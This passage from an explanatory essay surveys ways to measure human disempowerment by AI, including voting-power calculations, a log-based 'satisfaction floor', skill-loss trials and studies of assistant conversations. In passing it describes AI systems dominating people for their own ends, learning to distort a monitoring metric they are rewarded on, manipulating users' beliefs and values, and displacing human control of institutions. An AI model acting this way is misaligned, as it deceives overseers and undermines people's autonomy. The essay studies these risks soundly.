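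Bales mostly avoids judging how bad each loss would be. Incapacitation is the easiest to condemn, because people who suffer it can no longer look after themselves. Domination is harder to judge, since power over others can be legitimate. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains, but the players consent and the coach acts for their benefit. Bales thinks that someone who holds power over people but doesn't use it for their sake still dominates them, even if they happen to benefit, although the benefits then have to be weighed against the harm. By that standard, an AI administration that provided excellent services only because this suited its own purposes would dominate the people it served.

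Disenfranchisement is the hardest to judge. Bales points out that it matters whether a cruel dictator or a democratic public loses control. He also imagines a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would have no say in most of what happened, but he leaves open whether this should count as disempowerment. If the AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, it might even be just for them to have more influence, though Bales adds that this would not make it a good idea to create such a society.

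These distinctions also show why an AI gaining power is poor evidence that people have lost it. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer and gets rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more. An AI that found the cure could also increase its own ability and everybody else's. Control over a single decision is different, because people can't have the final say on a law if an AI has it.

### One voter among a million

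Human power is suited to detecting incapacitation because it measures what each person could attain. But a simple calculation shows that it can miss disenfranchisement almost completely.

Suppose a person and a million others vote on which of two laws to pass, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. The person's vote decides the result only if the others tie, which has a probability of about 0.0008. Voting for a law therefore raises its chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.5004. If the two laws are the only candidate goals and ζ is 2, the person has −0.998 bits of power. If the government then replaces the vote with a coin toss, the person's power falls to −1 bit, a loss of about 0.002 bits.

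As a group, the voters have lost much more. If they had all wanted the same law, they would have been able to guarantee that it passed, so the group's power falls from 1 bit to −1. The result of Heitzig and Potham's aggregate formula would barely change, because it is calculated from each individual's score. To detect disenfranchisement, a measure has to include what people could achieve together. That requires a model of how groups form and agree, which is harder to build than a model of one person.

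### Inferring ability from usage logs

A record of events cannot directly show that the townspeople could have had a library if they had wanted one. But people want different things, so a log of many people's attempts includes some who wanted a library and some who wanted a pool, and shows what happened to each.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this variety in what they call the satisfaction floor. It needs a list of *N* candidate goals and two statistics, which an operator can estimate from the logs of a deployed system:

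- *P* is how often people reach the goal they are pursuing.
- *K* is the average number of goals on the list that come true in a session, whether or not anyone intended them.

To see why these are useful, imagine shuffling the log so that each session is paired with a goal picked at random. The shuffled goal will match what happened with probability *K*/*N*. If real goals match much more often than shuffled ones, events must depend on what people were after. The formula turns the difference into bits:

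floor = *P* log₂ [*P* / (*K*/*N*)] + (1 − *P*) log₂ [(1 − *P*) / (1 − *K*/*N*)].

Suppose there are ten goals, people succeed 80 per cent of the time, and an average session meets 1.2 goals. A shuffled goal then matches 12 per cent of the time. The first term is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.12) = 2.19 and the second is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.88) = −0.43, so the floor is 1.76 bits. With ten equally likely goals, the maximum is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

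The floor is a lower limit on goal revelation, the amount an observer could learn about people's goals from events, but not on ability. The table shows how much the two can differ, again with ten goals.

| What happens | Success rate | Goals met per session | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 1.2 | 1.76 bits |
| More goals come true whatever people do | 80% | 5 | 0.28 bits |
| Pursuing a goal makes no difference | 80% | 8 | 0 bits |
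| Every goal always comes true | 100% | 10 | 0 bits |
| People never get what they pursue, but five other goals come true | 0% | 5 | 1 bit |

In the first three rows, the success rate stays at 80 per cent, so a record of achieved goals would show no change, but the floor falls to 0 as events stop depending on what people pursue. The floor is also 0 in the fourth row, although people there can have everything on the list and their human power is 3.32 bits. A fall in the floor could therefore mean either that people have lost influence or that they are better supplied.

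The last row shows that the floor can be positive when people always fail. In the earlier example of the buttons connected to the wrong doors, the floor even rises, from 0.65 bits with the correct wiring to 0.86 bits with the wires swapped, although nobody then opens the door they want. An operator who watched only this number would conclude that the faulty wiring was better. To avoid this mistake, the operator can check whether people succeed more often than they would if their goals were shuffled. The shuffled success rate is 45 per cent with either wiring, while the actual rate is 90 per cent with the correct wiring and 0 per cent with the swapped wiring.

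The formula also assumes that all the goals are equally likely, which makes it wrong for the town that builds only clinics. Everyone there wants a clinic and gets one, so *P* is 1, *K* is 1 and *N* is 4. The formula gives 2 bits, the maximum, although nothing the residents do has any effect. Shuffling the residents' actual goals corrects this to 0 bits, because every shuffled goal is also a clinic and matches just as often. But the result would also be 0 bits if the residents could have had a library by asking for one. If everyone in the log wanted a clinic, no calculation from the log can show whether they could have had anything else.

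Somebody also has to label what each user was trying to do, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say the result is only as good as those labels. It also depends on the list of goals and on how the operator divides the log into sessions. They recommend using the floor to monitor a system but never to train it, because a system rewarded based on this measurement would learn to distort it.

### Testing people without the AI

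An examination can measure what people are able to do without an AI, at least for one skill, whereas a log of their AI use cannot. Everyone who sits the examination is trying to reach the same goal, and the examiner can take the AI away, so the "if" in the definition of ability holds for every candidate.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments of this kind. The table gives Fan's figures for five of them.

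| Researchers | Participants | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | About 1,000 high-school mathematics students | 17% lower with an ordinary AI tutor, no detectable loss with one that gave hints |
| Shen and Tamkin | Professional software engineers learning a new code library | 17% lower |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 people in several trials | Lower by about 0.42 standard deviations |
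| Barcaui | 120 people | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 people | Higher by 0.27 standard deviations |

Bastani and colleagues' trial shows that achievement can rise while ability falls. Students with the ordinary tutor, based on GPT-4, did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but worse in the exam that followed. Other students used a version of the same model instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Compared with students without AI, they did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam. Both tutors would have looked successful from the practice scores alone.

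In Shen and Tamkin's study, the engineers who used AI learned less and didn't save a significant amount of time. In screen recordings, those who stayed engaged with the work appeared to learn more than those who delegated it. Contractor and Reyes found that people with AI learned more overall, and most of the gain remained a week later. But the pattern within their AI group was similar. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it.

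This pattern is plausible but not proven, because people chose how to use the assistant, and the more motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the type of tutor. Kumar and colleagues also used random assignment, in a trial where 968 people practised empathic communication. The AI assessed and guided the person's own attempts, and people improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

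Larger-scale evidence is harder to interpret. Fan cites Rismanchian and colleagues, who analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform that also tests its users. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and their results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. This is what one would expect if students were achieving more while becoming less able, but the study was not an experiment, so other changes may have contributed.

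Most companies that run AI assistants cannot make this comparison, because they see what people do with the assistant but never test them without it. In about 47 per cent of one set of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, the student gave an instruction and received a result with little further engagement. This figure does not measure how much the students learned. Fan concludes that nobody has shown AI to be eroding skills across the population, and that existing data could not show whether it is. The paper proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do alone.

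These tests measure ability more directly than anything else described here, but each covers only one skill, usually soon after people learned it. Losing a skill also may not mean losing power. *Who's in Charge?* does not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Similarly, a student with a dependable tutor can still solve the problems here and now, which is the sense of ability that Morriss called ableness. The lost skill matters if the tutor might break down, become too expensive or start refusing to help.

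### Reading conversations for signs of disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of disempowerment in people's everyday use of an AI assistant. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and two other research groups, used software that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They defined people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

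For example, someone might have to decide whether to support a building project that would destroy a forest. An AI might tell them the forest is worthless scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above nature, or write their public comment and get their position wrong. They could still have written their own comment, so they have lost no capacity, but the study would count all three cases as disempowering.

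By this definition, the prisoner in room A is not disempowered, provided that they know the door is locked and act according to their own values. Their human power is 0 bits all the same. A person in the hallway who has come to believe that the rooms are dangerous has the opposite problem. All the doors are open and their empowerment is unchanged, but they are situationally disempowered. (Human power would detect this if the model of their behaviour included the false belief and predicted that it would keep them out.)

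Because a conversation rarely shows what a person did next, the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word. A few returned to say they regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

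Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. This is direct evidence against treating approval as a sign that people are keeping control, although the researchers note that the higher approval could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Such conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The cause is uncertain because the kind of people who send feedback may have changed.

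The study therefore measures a proxy, the risk that people will believe, judge or do things they would later regret, rather than their ability to reach goals or the goals they have achieved. That risk matters for power because a person with false beliefs will often fail to reach their goals. But the risk could be low even if people lost all influence over their government.

Another approach tests the assistants instead of their users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores AI models on six behaviours that bear on human agency. Language models write the simulated users' requests, check that they are suitable, and grade the assistants' answers. Support for agency was low to moderate, and it varied widely between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models did not consistently give more support.

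A benchmark like this is easy to repeat with each new model, and developers could use it to find problems before anyone uses the model. But it is a less direct measure because it involves no people, and a high score may not mean that users become better able to reach their goals. Researchers could check this by giving people high-scoring or low-scoring assistants and then testing them without the assistants.

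### Measuring influence over institutions

None of these methods was built to detect the institutional loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues fear most. For the economy, they suggest tracking labour's share, AI's share as a separate category, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they propose comparing how much popular content people and AI each produce. For politics, their suggestions include measuring the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. They acknowledge that many of these systems have no outside standard to compare the results with.

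Most of these figures are proxies for ability, and some could mislead. Labour's share of the economy measures one source of bargaining power, and equating a resource with the power it brings is the vehicle fallacy. Counting the decisions that AI makes doesn't distinguish delegation from loss of control. A board that lets an AI choose suppliers but could take the task back tomorrow still has control, yet it would be counted the same as a board that no longer has anyone who understands the supply chain. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence as an unsolved research question.

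The influence of democratic procedures on outcomes is closer to a measure of ability, because it concerns what happens when people want something that an institution would not otherwise do. This applies Dowding's test for luck and power to the public. Researchers could look for cases in which voters, officials or managers rejected an AI system's recommendation, and record whether their decision took effect and how much time and other resources that took. People probably contest only decisions they think they can change, so such cases would make them look more powerful than they are. An organisation could reduce this bias by choosing some decisions at random and having its staff make them and carry them out without AI. This would be like an exam for the institution, but it would be expensive, and an organisation under heavy competition would have a reason to skip it.
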